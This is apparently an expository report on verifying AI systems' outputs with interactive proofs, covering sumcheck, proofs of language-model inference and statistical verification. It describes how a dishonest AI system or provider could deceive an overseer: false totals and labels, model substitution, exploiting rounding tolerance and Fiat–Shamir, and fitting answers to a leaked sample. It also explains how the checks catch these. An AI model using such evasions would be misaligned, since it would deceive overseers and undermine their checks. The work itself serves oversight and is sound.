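Lattice commitments rely on the difficulty of finding short vectors in grids with hundreds of dimensions. Efficient versions use grids with a repeating algebraic structure. On 30 November Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that solves certain problems on these structured lattices in quasi-polynomial time, about n^(log n) for structures of size n. A panel of cryptographers assessed it in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The attack would need far more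 than 2^1000 quantum operations against the smallest versions of the US encryption and signature standards. It is therefore no practical threat, though the panel expects improvements. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers on either kind of mainstream lattice system, and its results strengthen the case for unstructured lattices. CIRG also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices, which use OpenAI's refutation and give a slight speedup on ordinary computers. Commitments use lattices of different sizes from those in the standards, so their designers would have to redo these estimates.

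### The prover's bill

A protocol designed for one task can require very little extra computation and communication. In an experiment that Thaler reports, a simple program took 18.23 seconds to multiply two matrices with 2,048 rows and columns. The prover needed another 0.13 seconds to produce the proof, the verifier needed 0.30 seconds to check it, and the messages totaled 288 bytes. An optimized program would multiply the matrices much faster, so the proof would take longer relative to the multiplication.

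General systems cost far more. Flock, which uses hash trees, proves large batches of one operation, the basic step of the BLAKE3 hash function. Guan and colleagues ran it on a single processor core:

| BLAKE3 steps | Flock's proving time |
|---|---|
| 256 | 0.09 seconds |
| 16,384 | 0.48 seconds |
| 262,144 | 4.81 seconds |
| 1,048,576 | 19.8 seconds |

The last row amounts to hashing 67 megabytes, which an ordinary program does in roughly a tenth of a second. Proving is therefore hundreds of times slower than computing, even for a regular task that the proof system was built for. The commitments account for part of the proving time. An overseer that can reset the AI system to an earlier state doesn't need them, and Guan and colleagues found that the prover runs about twice as fast without them.

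Systems that accept any program are slower still. In 2025 Jolt's developers reported proving on the order of a million processor instructions a second on a 32-core machine, while a single ordinary core executes billions. An analysis of a trillion instructions, which takes minutes to run on one core, would take about 12 days to prove at Jolt's reported speed.

Checking remains fast. *WHIR*, a hash-based commitment that Arnon and three colleagues published in 2025, takes 1.2 seconds to commit to a table of four million numbers and prove one value of its extension. The proof is 63 kilobytes, and the verifier checks it in 360 microseconds. In the tax office example, whoever pays for the AI system's computing time therefore bears almost all the cost of a general proof.

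The Isabelle proof of sumcheck doesn't cover the hash functions, commitments and processor circuits that a general system adds. Researchers have started verifying those parts. In 2024 Carl Kwan, Quang Dao and Thaler used ACL2, another proof-checking system, to verify that the tables Jolt uses for processor instructions give the correct results. If a table were wrong, an honest prover using a sound protocol would certify the wrong answer.

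## Can the method verify what a neural network computed?

A neural network is a program, so an overseer could ask for a proof of the entire run that produced an AI system's answer. A language model with 32 billion parameters does roughly 32 billion multiplications for every token, which is a word or piece of a word. A proof system for general programs that handles a million processor instructions a second would need about nine hours per token.

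The structure of a neural network makes its computation easier to verify. A network passes numbers called activations through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies them by a matrix of weights, which are numbers learned in training, and then applies some simpler steps. The matrix products account for nearly all the multiplications, and sumcheck can prove them correct with very little extra computation.

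### A matrix product as a short sum

The layer-by-layer protocol would treat a product of two n-by-n matrices as a circuit with n³ multiplications. Thaler's 2013 protocol, which the regression check relied on, works directly with the definition of the product. If C = AB, every entry of C is a sum of n terms:

C(i, j) = Σ A(i, k)·B(k, j), with k running over the columns of A.

Write the row and column numbers in binary, and let f_A, f_B and f_C be the multilinear extensions of the three matrices. Then

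f_C(x, y) = Σ f_A(x, k)·f_B(k, y)

for every x and y in the field, because both sides are multilinear and agree at every row and column number.

The verifier picks a random point (r, s), and the two parties run sumcheck on f_A(r, k)·f_B(k, s), with the digits of k as the variables. The sum has only n terms, so sumcheck takes log₂ n rounds.

The matrices from Freivalds' check, A with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and B with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), have the extensions f_A(x, k) = 1 + 2x + k and f_B(k, y) = 5 + 2k + y. The extension of their product is f_C(x, y) = 19 + 24x + 3y + 4xy. If the verifier picks x = 3 and y = 10, f_C equals 39 modulo 101. The prover sends (7 + X)(15 + 2X), which reduces to 4 + 29X + 2X² modulo 101. Its values at 0 and 1 are 4 and 35, which add up to 39 as required. At the challenge X = 6 the polynomial equals 48, and the verifier compares that with f_A(3, 6)·f_B(6, 10) =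 13 × 27 = 351, which is also 48 modulo 101.

The false product with rows (20, 21) and (43, 50) passed Freivalds' check for two of the four possible vectors. Its extension differs from the true one by (1 − x)(1 − 2y), which is zero only if x = 1 or y = 51. At (3, 10), the prover would have to defend a value of 77, when the true value is 39.

For n = 4,096, the schoolbook method takes 69 billion multiplications. To prove the result, the prover combines the rows of A into one row and the columns of B into one column. This takes about 34 million multiplications, or one for every 2,000 in the product itself, and the rounds add very little. The prover sends 36 numbers in 12 rounds and then two final values, and the soundness error is at most 48/|F|.

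As in the layer-by-layer protocol, the method reduces a claim about one layer's output to a claim about the layer before it, and finally to a claim about the prompt, which the overseer has. The overseer therefore doesn't need to receive the network's product matrices. Each layer also produces a claim about its weights. To make these claims checkable, the model's owner commits to the weights once, and the prover shows that each value it states is consistent with that commitment.

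### Activations, softmax and rounding

A network made only of matrix products would be no more powerful than a single matrix, so every layer also includes nonlinear steps. A common one is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU is zero for about half of the field's p elements, so a polynomial that computes it needs a degree of at least about p/2, which would make sumcheck's messages impractically long.

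One remedy is to split each number into bits. For a 16-bit number, the prover commits to a sign bit and 15 binary digits. The verifier checks that every bit b satisfies b² = b and that the bits together give the number. ReLU is then the number times (1 − sign bit). The prover therefore commits to 16 extra values for every activation.

Newer systems mostly use lookup tables. The table lists every possible input with its correct output, and the prover shows that each pair it used is somewhere in the table. With a random number α, the two parties first combine each pair (a, b) into the single number a + αb. Let w₁, w₂ and so on be the combined pairs the prover used, let t₁, t₂ and so on be the table's entries, and let mⱼ be the number of times the prover used entry j. Then at a random point X,

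Σ 1/(X − wᵢ) = Σ mⱼ/(X − tⱼ).

If the prover used a pair that isn't in the table, the left side has a fraction that nothing on the right can match, so the two sides differ at almost every X. A variant of the layer-by-layer protocol can check both sums.

The argument fails if the number of lookups reaches the prime p. A prover could then use a wrong pair exactly p times, and that pair's fractions would add up to p/(X − w), which is zero modulo p. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a proof system for language models that needs about 700 billion lookups for a text of 16,384 tokens, while its p is only about 2.1 billion. The system therefore divides the lookups into batches of at most 2^30, which is less than p, and checks each batch separately.

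Softmax turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. It takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials. The exponentials can come from a table, and the division can use a quotient and a remainder. Normalization rescales the activations by their typical size, which requires a square root. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains that square roots can come from tables too.

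Rounding is another division with remainder, and networks that work with whole numbers must round often because every matrix product makes the numbers longer. The numbers must also stay below the prime. A sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers can reach 2^29, which is close enough to Sable's p that Solberg had to prove a bound for each intermediate value. Without those bounds, a prover could change a result by a multiple of p and still pass the check.

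These extra steps now take most of the proving time. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) measured proving times for four models with one to two billion parameters on 512 tokens. The matrix products with the weights took only 4 to 6 seconds in total, while softmax alone took 56–64% of the proving time.

### From digits to language models

SafetyNets, which Zahra Ghodsi, Tianyu Gu and Siddharth Garg presented in 2017, avoided the hard steps by replacing the activation function with squaring, a polynomial of degree 2. It proved that the results of networks with three or four layers were correct. One of these networks recognized handwritten digits with 99.4% accuracy.

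In 2021 zkCNN took 88 seconds to prove that an image classifier with 15 million parameters had run correctly. It used a protocol designed for convolutions, in which a small matrix of weights slides across an image. *Modular Sumcheck Proofs with Applications to Machine Learning and Image Processing* (Balbás, Fiore and colleagues, 2023) rewrote the convolution as a matrix product to use Thaler's protocol. Its proofs were up to ten times shorter than zkCNN's and up to five times faster to produce.

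Later work extended the method to language models, and zkLLM (2024) reached 13 billion parameters, with a proof of under 200 kilobytes for 2,048 tokens. Progress was slower on ordinary processors. In *zkGPT*, Qu, Sun and colleagues proved a run of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, in about 22 seconds. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* cites a 2025 figure of 150 seconds per token for an 8-billion-parameter model on one core.

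Two systems from November 2026 handle much larger models. Sable proves runs of models with about 32 billion parameters. FlashProve, from Anthropic, proves runs of Llama 4 Maverick, which has 401 billion parameters but uses only 16 billion of them for any one token. All three systems in the table ran on a single graphics processor (GPU), though zkLLM's was several years older.

| System | Parameters | Tokens per proof | Proving time per token | Proof size |
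|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion | 2,048 | 0.39 seconds | under 200 KB |
| Sable | 32 billion | 4,096 | 0.023 seconds | 135 MiB |
| FlashProve | 401 billion (16 billion in use) | 1,024 | 0.009 seconds | about 19 MB |

Producing a Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens, and costs 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens at public GPU prices. Checking the proof takes 19 seconds on one processor core. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times for FlashProve.

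FlashProve's low time per token is a little misleading, because by default a proof covers 1,024 tokens of text but confirms only the token that follows them. That works out to about nine seconds of GPU time per confirmed token, by Solberg's figures. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but against a looser standard. Sable confirms the whole reply, including any random word choices and the point where the model stopped. But FlashProve's proofs are zero-knowledge, so they reveal nothing about the weights, while each Sable proof leaks a little information about them. About 19,000 Sable proofs would be enough to reconstruct the model.

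### What whole numbers cost in accuracy

All three systems replace the original model's floating-point arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic. This had a tiny effect on predictions in zkLLM, where the largest model's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, rose from 6.520 to 6.528.

Sable's whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B has 8.3% higher perplexity than the original, and its most likely next token matches the original's only 86.3% of the time. For FlashProve's model, the most likely token differed from the 16-bit version's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. These differences affect the quality of the answers less than one might expect. With two newer models, Sable's versions scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on a test of general knowledge and a test of school mathematics.

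A provider can't serve the original model and then prove the reply with the whole-number version, because a single different token changes what the model writes after it. The provider has to serve the whole-number version from the start.

### Running the model again

The overseer could instead run the model a second time and compare the results. This takes about as much computation as the first run, while a proof takes some 40 to 95 times as much. But rerunning the model requires its weights and the hardware to run them, and with a closed model the overseer has neither. With Sable, the overseer needs only one processor core and time to wait.

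Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes a system for checking compliance with an AI agreement between rival states. Its first choice is re-running the computation, with zero-knowledge proofs as the fallback if they mature. Devices on the network cables record cryptographic fingerprints of all traffic. Inspectors later pick random records, and three isolated clusters inside the data center re-run them. Each side trusts one cluster and a third party trusts the last, and nothing leaves unless the clusters' results agree.

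If 3,000 randomly chosen records all pass, the inspectors can be 95% confident that at most 0.1% of all records are false. Sampling requests in the same way makes proofs affordable. At FlashProve's overhead, proving one request in a thousand would add 7 to 9.5% to the computing bill, which is just under the 10% that Cankaya considers politically acceptable but well above the hoped-for 1%. The tax office has an easier problem because it can ask for a proof of the one analysis it cares about.

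Re-running a computation is also difficult because floating-point results aren't always repeatable. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 gives 0, because the 1 disappears in rounding, but (10^16 − 10^16) + 1 gives 1. A GPU adds numbers in an order that depends on the hardware, the software and the number of requests it handles at once. Cankaya argues that a data center can record these details, and that an auditor can then reproduce the results exactly. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, instead compare compact fingerprints of the activations, which should be close even when they aren't identical. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, also look for a method that takes less computation than a full proof, because they consider the prover's overhead prohibitive.

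### Sumcheck with approximate numbers

*Sum-check protocol for approximate computations*, by Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, shows that sumcheck can tolerate rounding. The protocol has the same rounds as the original, but the verifier accepts two values as equal if they differ by no more than a tolerance δ, which shrinks as the rounds go on. Both parties can then use ordinary approximate arithmetic.

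The soundness proof has to change because a prover can now reduce its error gradually. Suppose the challenges are real numbers between 0 and 1, and the prover's total is too high by 8. The prover can send a polynomial that exceeds the correct one by 8X. In a finite field, it escapes detection only if the challenge is exactly 0. With real numbers, a challenge of 0.1 reduces the error to 0.8, and another challenge of 0.1 in the next round reduces it to 0.08. After enough rounds, the error may be below the tolerance.

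Complex numbers make it harder for the prover to cheat. If the verifier picks its challenges from evenly spaced points on the circle of complex numbers with absolute value 1, then 8X has absolute value 8 at each point, and the prover gains nothing. Other false messages become small on parts of the circle, but a low-degree polynomial that is large somewhere on the circle can be small only on a limited part of it. The verifier relies on this fact instead of the limit on the number of roots.

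Let Δ be the error in the prover's claim, S the set of possible challenges, v the number of variables and d the degree in each. The soundness error is at most

vd/|S| + 2^v·((v + 1)δ/Δ)^(1/c),

where c is about 2d. The first term is the ordinary bound for sumcheck. The second is small only if the tolerance is far smaller than the error that the verifier wants to catch.

For the sum of products of two lists with 2^30 (about a billion) entries each, Bitan and colleagues calculate that the tolerance must be 2^111 times smaller than the error to catch a false claim at least half the time. Ordinary 64-bit numbers are not precise enough for this, but two extra 64-bit words per number provide the precision. With a factor of 2^227 and enough possible challenges, the soundness error falls below one in a billion.

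Fiat–Shamir is much less secure with approximate sumcheck than with ordinary sumcheck. A prover can try many versions of each message and shrink the error a little in every round. The chance of sufficient progress in one round is at most d/|S| + 2(δ/Δ)^(1/(vd)). In the example with the factor of 2^227, this bound is about 15%, which allows a prover to cheat successfully after a handful of attempts per round. Bitan and colleagues describe a strategy that comes close to the bound. Lowering the bound to 2^−128 would require a factor of about 2^7740. An overseer using approximate sumcheck should therefore send the challenges live.

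The method can't yet check a whole network either. The layer-by-layer protocol needs to test polynomials in many variables at a random point, but such a polynomial can be nearly zero over most of its domain and large elsewhere. Bitan and colleagues leave this extension open and point out that nobody has a suitable commitment for approximate values.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) keeps finite fields but proves runs of the original floating-point model. Its proofs limit the rounding error of each operation separately. In tests with five models, the check wrongly rejected none of about 1.85 million blocks of matrix products, and checking an 8-megabyte proof took 10 milliseconds. It is not yet known how much a dishonest provider could change the result within those limits. If the provider can choose the direction of every rounding error, many small errors might add up to a different answer.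 Bitan and colleagues call this an inherent challenge for proofs of machine learning.

### A proof of origin

All of these systems prove that a model with particular committed weights, given a particular prompt and random seed, produced a particular output. This helps against two threats mentioned in Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026): routing services that secretly substitute another model to save money, and attackers who tamper with replies on the way to the user. Neither could supply a valid proof. Balbás and colleagues give the example of a bank that proves it decided on a loan using a certified model and only the data the customer had supplied.

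But a proof of inference doesn't show that the output is true. If the AI system tells the tax office that the payments add up to 4 billion when they add up to 5 billion, a valid proof shows only that this model wrote "4 billion" in reply to this prompt. To find the mistake, the overseer has to check the total, for example by using sumcheck on the payment data. That check works the same way no matter which model produced the number or how.

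Proofs of inference cover even less when the system uses tools. A model that analyzes a billion payments writes a program instead of reading them all in its prompt. Another machine runs the program, and the result goes back to the model as text. Solberg notes that such text counts as part of the input, so the client can rely on the proof only to the extent that it knows where the text came from. The proof would still be valid if the AI system ran its analysis on the wrong file.

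### Models that prove their answers

Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum proposed a different approach in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024). They train a model to give an answer and then convince a fixed verifier, through an interactive proof, that the answer is correct. The proof doesn't have to show how the model computed the answer.

Soundness has its usual meaning here, but the model only has to give an answer and a convincing proof with high probability for inputs from a given distribution. If training goes badly, the model is less useful, but the verifier still rejects its wrong answers.

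The test case is the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers. For 84 and 30, the answer is 6, and the proof consists of the numbers −1 and 3, because −1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6. The verifier checks this equation and checks that 6 divides both numbers. Any common divisor of 84 and 30 must also divide this sum, so none can be larger than 6. A false answer has no proof. For example, 3 divides both numbers, but no whole-number multiples of 84 and 30 add up to 3, because every such sum is a multiple of 6.

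The researchers trained a small language model, with about six million parameters, on numbers up to 10,000. Without any training in proofs, it gave the right answer 99.8% of the time. They then compared three ways of teaching it to prove its answers.

| Training | Answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|
| Imitating conversations that the verifier accepted | 60.3% |
| The same, followed by reinforcement learning | 78.3% |
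| Imitating conversations with the intermediate steps written out | 96.0% |

In the reinforcement learning stage, the model produces its own proofs and learns from the ones the verifier accepts. This works only if the verifier already accepts some of them, so imitation comes first. The intermediate steps in the third method come from Euclid's algorithm, the standard way to find the two multipliers. In all three cases about 99% of the answers were correct, so most failures were correct answers with bad proofs.

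Lewis Hammond and Sam Adam-Day studied a related problem in *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2025), with tasks that include finding bugs in code. Their verifier is also a trained network, which allows tasks for which nobody can write a verifier by hand. But soundness depends on how well the training worked, and a stronger prover may find weaknesses that the training missed.

The use of fixed verifiers has gone furthest in mathematics, where AI systems now write proofs in Lean, including one for the lower bound for matrix multiplication. A model doesn't have to learn to prove the tax office's totals and counts, because it can call an ordinary sumcheck program as a tool and pass on the messages. Learning to prove claims becomes worthwhile when finding a proof takes skill but checking it doesn't. Somebody still has to state the claim precisely enough for a program to check.

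## Can conclusions about a population or a trained model be checked with less data than it took to reach them?

Sumcheck can prove exact statistics about last year's billion payments, but it can't prove that a rule fitted to those payments will work next year, or that no better rule exists. The last two conclusions are about the population the data came from, and nobody has a table of the whole population. An overseer can learn about it only by drawing samples, which may be expensive. For example, an inspector has to investigate an invoice to find out whether a fraud-detection rule was right about it.

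A proof that the AI system ran its analysis correctly doesn't show that the result is good. In *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (2020), Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues point out that a flawless computation on skewed data can produce a bad model, and that a training method can do badly even on good data. They look for proofs that a result is good, however the prover found it.

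Such proofs make little use of low-degree polynomials, because the overseer has no complete table to extend. Most of the protocols rely instead on statistical tests or on questions whose answers the overseer secretly knows.

### Checking an error rate

Suppose the AI system claims that its rule misclassifies 15% of invoices, and the overseer wants to catch a claim that is off by one percentage point. The method that Couteau and colleagues use for checking shares works here too, and the overseer again has to evaluate only about 1/g cases to detect a gap of g. But it also has to draw about 1/g² fresh cases itself. For a gap of one percentage point, it must draw on the order of 10,000 new invoices, of which inspectors investigate about 100. No protocol can work with substantially fewer fresh cases unless the error rate is close to 0 or 1.

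One version of their protocol uses the coin-tossing procedure that sumcheck improves on. It repeatedly picks a random half of the sample until one invoice remains, which an inspector checks. This procedure is impractical for exact totals but works for rates. If a claimed rate is off by g, the claimed and true values for individual invoices differ by at least g on average. Each run therefore exposes the error with probability at least g, so 300 runs will catch an error of one percentage point 95% of the time.

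This version also allows for inspectors who sometimes disagree with the AI system's own graders. If their verdicts differ by κ on average, the usable gap shrinks from g to g − 2κ. With a gap of five points and an average disagreement of two, the usable gap is one point, and the number of investigations rises from about 20 to about 500, ignoring constant factors.

### Is there a better rule?

Goldwasser and colleagues introduced PAC verification, which checks claims that a rule is nearly the best of its kind. An error rate alone can't establish this, because 15% may be excellent for a hard problem but poor for an easy one. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a standard model of machine learning.

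Fix a class H of allowed rules and a tolerance ε. Let L(h) be the probability that rule h misclassifies a random case, and L(H) the lowest error rate that rules in the class can achieve. After an exchange with the prover, the verifier either rejects or outputs a rule. With an honest prover, it must output a rule h with

L(h) ≤ L(H) + ε

with probability at least 1 − δ. With any other prover, it must either reject or output such a rule, again with probability at least 1 − δ. The verifier draws its own samples, and the prover may have unlimited computing power.

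If the overseer already knows that some rule in the class is almost perfect, it only has to measure the proposed rule's error rate. The number of samples this takes doesn't depend on how complicated the class is. Otherwise, the overseer also needs evidence about all the other rules, and there may be infinitely many.

For some classes, the prover can supply that evidence in a short message. Suppose every invoice has a risk score, and each allowed rule flags all invoices that score at or above some threshold. The AI system proposes a threshold of 50 and reports that 8% of all invoices are fraudulent and score below 50, while another 8% are honest and score 50 or more. The proposed rule gets both groups wrong, so its error rate is 16%. A higher threshold would still miss every fraudulent invoice below 50, and a lower one would still flag every honest invoice at 50 or above, so no threshold has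 an error rate below 8%. Once the overseer has confirmed the two shares with a modest sample, it knows that the proposed rule makes at most twice as many errors as the best one.

If each of d lines of business has its own threshold, learning the thresholds takes a number of samples proportional to d. To check them, the overseer has to confirm a list of shares that the AI system has already stated, and a statistical test called an identity tester can do this with about √d samples. Such tests can use repeated values, which give information about the whole distribution long before the overseer has seen most of the values. If a million values are equally likely, the first repeat comes after about 1,250 random draws on average. If only half of the values ever occur, it comes after about 890.

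Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that an overseer without a prover needs about d samples, up to logarithmic factors, to estimate how well the best thresholds would do. The saving therefore comes from the prover's help, and it applies to the weaker guarantee of at most twice the lowest error rate, plus ε.

### How large the saving can be

Learning a rule whose error rate is within ε of the best in its class takes about d/ε² samples, where d is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the rules in the class can label in every possible way. Mutreja and Shafer (2023) proved in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms* that verifying such a rule takes at least about √d/ε² samples, whatever the class, so the reduction is at most quadratic in d.

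The proof uses d cases that the rules in the class can label in every possible way. If fair coin tosses decide the labels, no rule has an error rate below 50%. If the coins have small hidden biases, the best rule has an error rate of 50% minus ε. A verifier has to distinguish these two situations, and that alone takes about √d/ε² samples.

Mutreja and Shafer also gave a protocol without the factor of two for rules that flag every score in any of d intervals. With 10,000 intervals and a tolerance of ten percentage points, learning takes about a million samples and verifying takes about 32,000, ignoring constant factors. But their honest prover needs more than ten trillion samples, because it has to describe the population very accurately. An AI system would therefore need far more data to act as the prover than to learn the rule, though records of the entire population would be enough.

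*Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, July 2026) extended this kind of protocol from intervals on a line to non-overlapping rectangles in several dimensions. But Goldwasser and colleagues constructed a class of rules for which verifying that a rule is nearly the best takes as many samples as learning it, up to a logarithmic factor.

### Random examples instead of chosen questions

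A verifier can also use a kind of data that is easier to obtain. Suppose the AI system studies a program that approves or refuses rebates based on yes-or-no facts. The AI system can submit invented cases to the program, while the overseer has only a file of random past decisions.

Goldwasser and colleagues gave a protocol for this situation that works if the program's rule is Fourier-sparse, meaning it is a weighted sum of a few parities. A parity depends only on whether the number of "yes" answers among certain facts is odd or even. Researchers believe finding the right parities from random examples alone is hard, but a known algorithm can find them if it can choose which cases to ask about.

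The overseer runs this algorithm and has the AI system answer the algorithm's questions. The overseer also mixes in questions whose answers it already knows from its own file. The AI system can't distinguish these from the rest, so it can't often give false answers without being caught. Once the overseer has the parities, it estimates their weights from its own examples. The proof assumes that every combination of facts is equally likely, which is rarely true of real tax records.

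### Properties of a distribution

Other conclusions concern how a population is spread over its possible values, such as how many different firms use a service or how evenly payments are divided among them. *Proofs of Proximity for Distribution Testing* (Chiesa and Gur, 2018) began the study of proofs for such claims. The verifier draws random samples, and the prover knows the whole distribution. As in interactive proofs of proximity, the verifier only has to reject distributions that are far from having the claimed property. The distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of values.

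The table shows roughly how many samples the verifier needs when there are a million possible values, ignoring constant factors and the accuracy required. Entropy measures how unpredictable a random draw is.

| Claim | Samples without a prover | Samples with a prover |
|---|---|---|
| Number of values that occur, entropy, or distance from uniform | 72,000 | 1,000 |
| The same claims, if the prover sees the verifier's random choices | 72,000 | 10,000 |
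| All values are equally likely | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| The distribution is far from uniform | 72,000 | a constant number |
| Two unknown distributions are far apart | 10,000 | a constant number, with two provers |

In general, for N values, 72,000 becomes N/log N, 10,000 becomes N^(2/3) and 1,000 becomes √N. The protocols in the first row, which Tal Herman and Guy Rothblum found in 2022, need only two messages. According to *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* (2026), nobody knows whether a protocol with public random choices could also work with about √N samples.

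Chiesa and Gur proved that a prover can't help a verifier check that all values are equally likely. That claim specifies the whole distribution, so the verifier could work out an honest prover's answers itself and turn any protocol into a test that needs no prover. Such a test takes about √N samples.

The opposite claim, that a distribution is not uniform, is much easier to prove. *Verification of Statistical Properties* (Canonne, Polgar and colleagues, November 2026) gives a protocol for it. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to send the prover a value drawn from the real distribution or one drawn uniformly at random, and the prover has to guess which it was. If the distribution is uniform, no prover can be right more than half the time.

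Suppose 10% of a million firms make 90% of the payments. The AI system guesses "real" whenever it receives one of these firms, and it is right 90% of the time. The overseer could run 25 rounds and accept if at least 19 guesses are right. An honest system would pass 99% of the time. If every firm were equally likely to be the payer, though, any system would pass less than 1% of the time. The overseer needs at most 25 real payments, and would need no more even if there were a billion firms.

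The same idea works for two companies that want to show a buyer that their datasets differ. Each company knows only its own data, and the companies can't communicate during the protocol.

These protocols assume that the prover knows the full distribution. Couteau and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Herman and Rothblum that rules out useful protocols for uniformity and several other properties if the honest prover also has only a limited sample. In *Interactive Proofs For Distribution Testing With Conditional Oracles*, Biswas, Bun and colleagues (2025) instead strengthen the verifier by letting it request samples from a part of the distribution that it chooses.

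The AI system could also list the probability of every value. Mutreja and Shafer show that the overseer can check a list of N probabilities to within a tolerance ε using about √N/ε² samples, while learning the probabilities takes about N/ε². For a million values and a tolerance of ten percentage points, that is about 100,000 samples instead of 100 million. Low-degree polynomials are useful again here, because any calculation on the list is an exact claim that sumcheck can check. *How to Verify Any (Reasonable) Distribution Property* (2024) gives protocols for a very broad range of properties, but they are arguments that rely on hash functions.

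Testing whether N combinations are all equally likely takes about √N samples, which can be far too many. With 60 yes-or-no facts about each firm, there are 2^60 possible combinations, so the test takes about a billion samples. Bun and colleagues therefore test only for differences that a simple rule, such as a small decision tree, could reveal by picking out an overrepresented group of firms. The number of samples then depends on the VC dimension of the set of rules instead of the number of combinations.

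### Thousands of questions to the same data

An AI system that analyzes data usually runs many queries, each of which depends on earlier answers. If it runs them all on the same sample, its conclusions may describe accidents of that sample. The best known methods need about √k/τ² data points to answer k such queries about averages to within τ, and researchers have shown that this is nearly optimal.

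Checking the answers takes far less data. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (Ngo and Kim, 2026) describes a scheme in which the AI system publishes its conclusion together with all k answers. The overseer follows the algorithm using these answers, and so learns every question before looking at its own data. It can then check all the answers on one sample of about (log k)/τ² records. For k = one million questions and a tolerance τ of one percentage point, that is about 140,000 records instead of ten million, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

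If the check passes, the conclusion holds for the overseer's population, even if the AI system used data from a different one. For example, a tax office in another country could check the same certificate against its own records. The overseer still has to go through every step of the algorithm, so the check saves data but not time. For algorithms that make random choices, Ngo and Kim use the Fiat–Shamir transform, which makes the certificate an argument.

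The AI system must not see the overseer's sample before it publishes the certificate. Otherwise it could choose answers that fit the sample but are wrong for the population.

### Which training examples influenced a model?

Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a model's behavior, such as its prediction for one test case. A developer might use the results to decide how much to pay the people who supplied the data. The most direct method is to train many models on random parts of the dataset, then fit a score for each example that predicts the effect of including it or leaving it out. One project in 2022 trained three million small image classifiers to do this.

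*Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel, 2025) describes a developer who computes the correct attribution scores, halves them and so pays out half as much. An overseer could train some models itself and measure how well the halved scores predict those models' behavior, but it wouldn't know whether better scores existed. As in PAC verification, it has to compare the proposed answer with the best possible one, here by checking that the scores' mean squared error is within ε of the lowest that any set of scores can achieve.

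The protocol has two messages:

1. The overseer sends a list of random training subsets, with a random seed for each. The list has about 1/ε³ entries, and the overseer secretly marks about 1/ε² of them.
2. The developer trains a model on every subset and returns all the models with the attribution scores.

The overseer then retrains the marked models and rejects if any doesn't match. It trains about 1/ε² more models to measure the error of the scores, and uses the developer's models to estimate the lowest possible error. It also rejects if the scores' error is noticeably higher than that estimate.

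To estimate the lowest error without finding the best scores, the overseer looks at pairs of training subsets that overlap to different degrees. Let h(ρ) be the average product of the two models' outputs, where ρ runs from 0 for unrelated subsets to 1 for identical ones. Then

h(ρ) = B₀ + B₁ρ + B₂ρ² + …,

where B₁ is the part of the behavior that comes from single examples, and B₂ and later terms come from combinations of two or more. Attribution scores can't capture combinations, so the lowest possible error is h(1) − B₀ − B₁. The overseer fits a polynomial of degree 2 to a few values of h to estimate B₀ and B₁.

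This polynomial only fits a curve, and the protocol's soundness comes from the spot checks. If the developer falsifies many models, the overseer will probably retrain one of them, and falsifying only a few hardly changes the estimate. The matching step assumes that training with the same seed gives the same model, or one the overseer can recognize as equivalent, which isn't always true on GPUs.

The number of models the overseer trains does not depend on the size of the dataset, but it grows quickly as the tolerance ε shrinks. Ignoring constant factors, an ε of 0.1 requires about 100 retrainings and an ε of 0.01 about 10,000. The paper proves these bounds but reports no experiments, so it does not give the number of retrainings for a real model.

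Even the stricter tolerance may be too loose for setting payments. Suppose the model's output lies between −1 and 1, and each subset includes every example with probability 1/2. The squares of the best scores then add up to at most 1, so with 50,000 examples a typical score is at most about 0.0045. Changing one score by 0.1 raises the mean squared error by 0.01. A developer could therefore give one favored contributor more than 20 times the typical score and still meet the guarantee.

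## Why does the method break when steps depend on human judgement or outside sources?

Many analyses include steps that no program defines. Suppose a consumer agency gives an AI system ten million complaints and asks how many are about safety. Reasonable people would disagree about whether to count a complaint that a toaster "gets rather hot", so the agency uses one experienced official's judgement as its standard. At 30 seconds per complaint, the official would need about 42 working years to label them all. The AI system instead predicts how the official would label each complaint, and reports that 1,204,417 are about safety.

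Computer scientists model such a judge as an oracle, a function that a program can query without seeing how it works. The program submits a complaint and receives 1 for safety or 0 for anything else. A web search, a laboratory test or another company's language model can also be an oracle.

Checking a calculation made from the AI system's labels doesn't show that the labels are the ones the official would give. The ten million labels fit into 1.25 megabytes, and the overseer's computer can add them without help. If the labels feed into a much longer calculation, sumcheck can verify that calculation.

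### A complaint numbered (5, 7)

Suppose there are only four complaints, at the positions (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), and the official would label them 1, 0, 1 and 1. The multilinear extension of these labels is

f(x₁, x₂) = 1 − x₂ + x₁x₂,

and the correct count is 3. The AI system labels all four as safety complaints and claims a count of 4. The extension of its own table is the constant 1, so it sends the constant 2 in the first round of sumcheck and the constant 1 in the second. Both messages pass. If the challenges are 5 and 7, the overseer then has to compare 1 with f(5, 7), which is 29.

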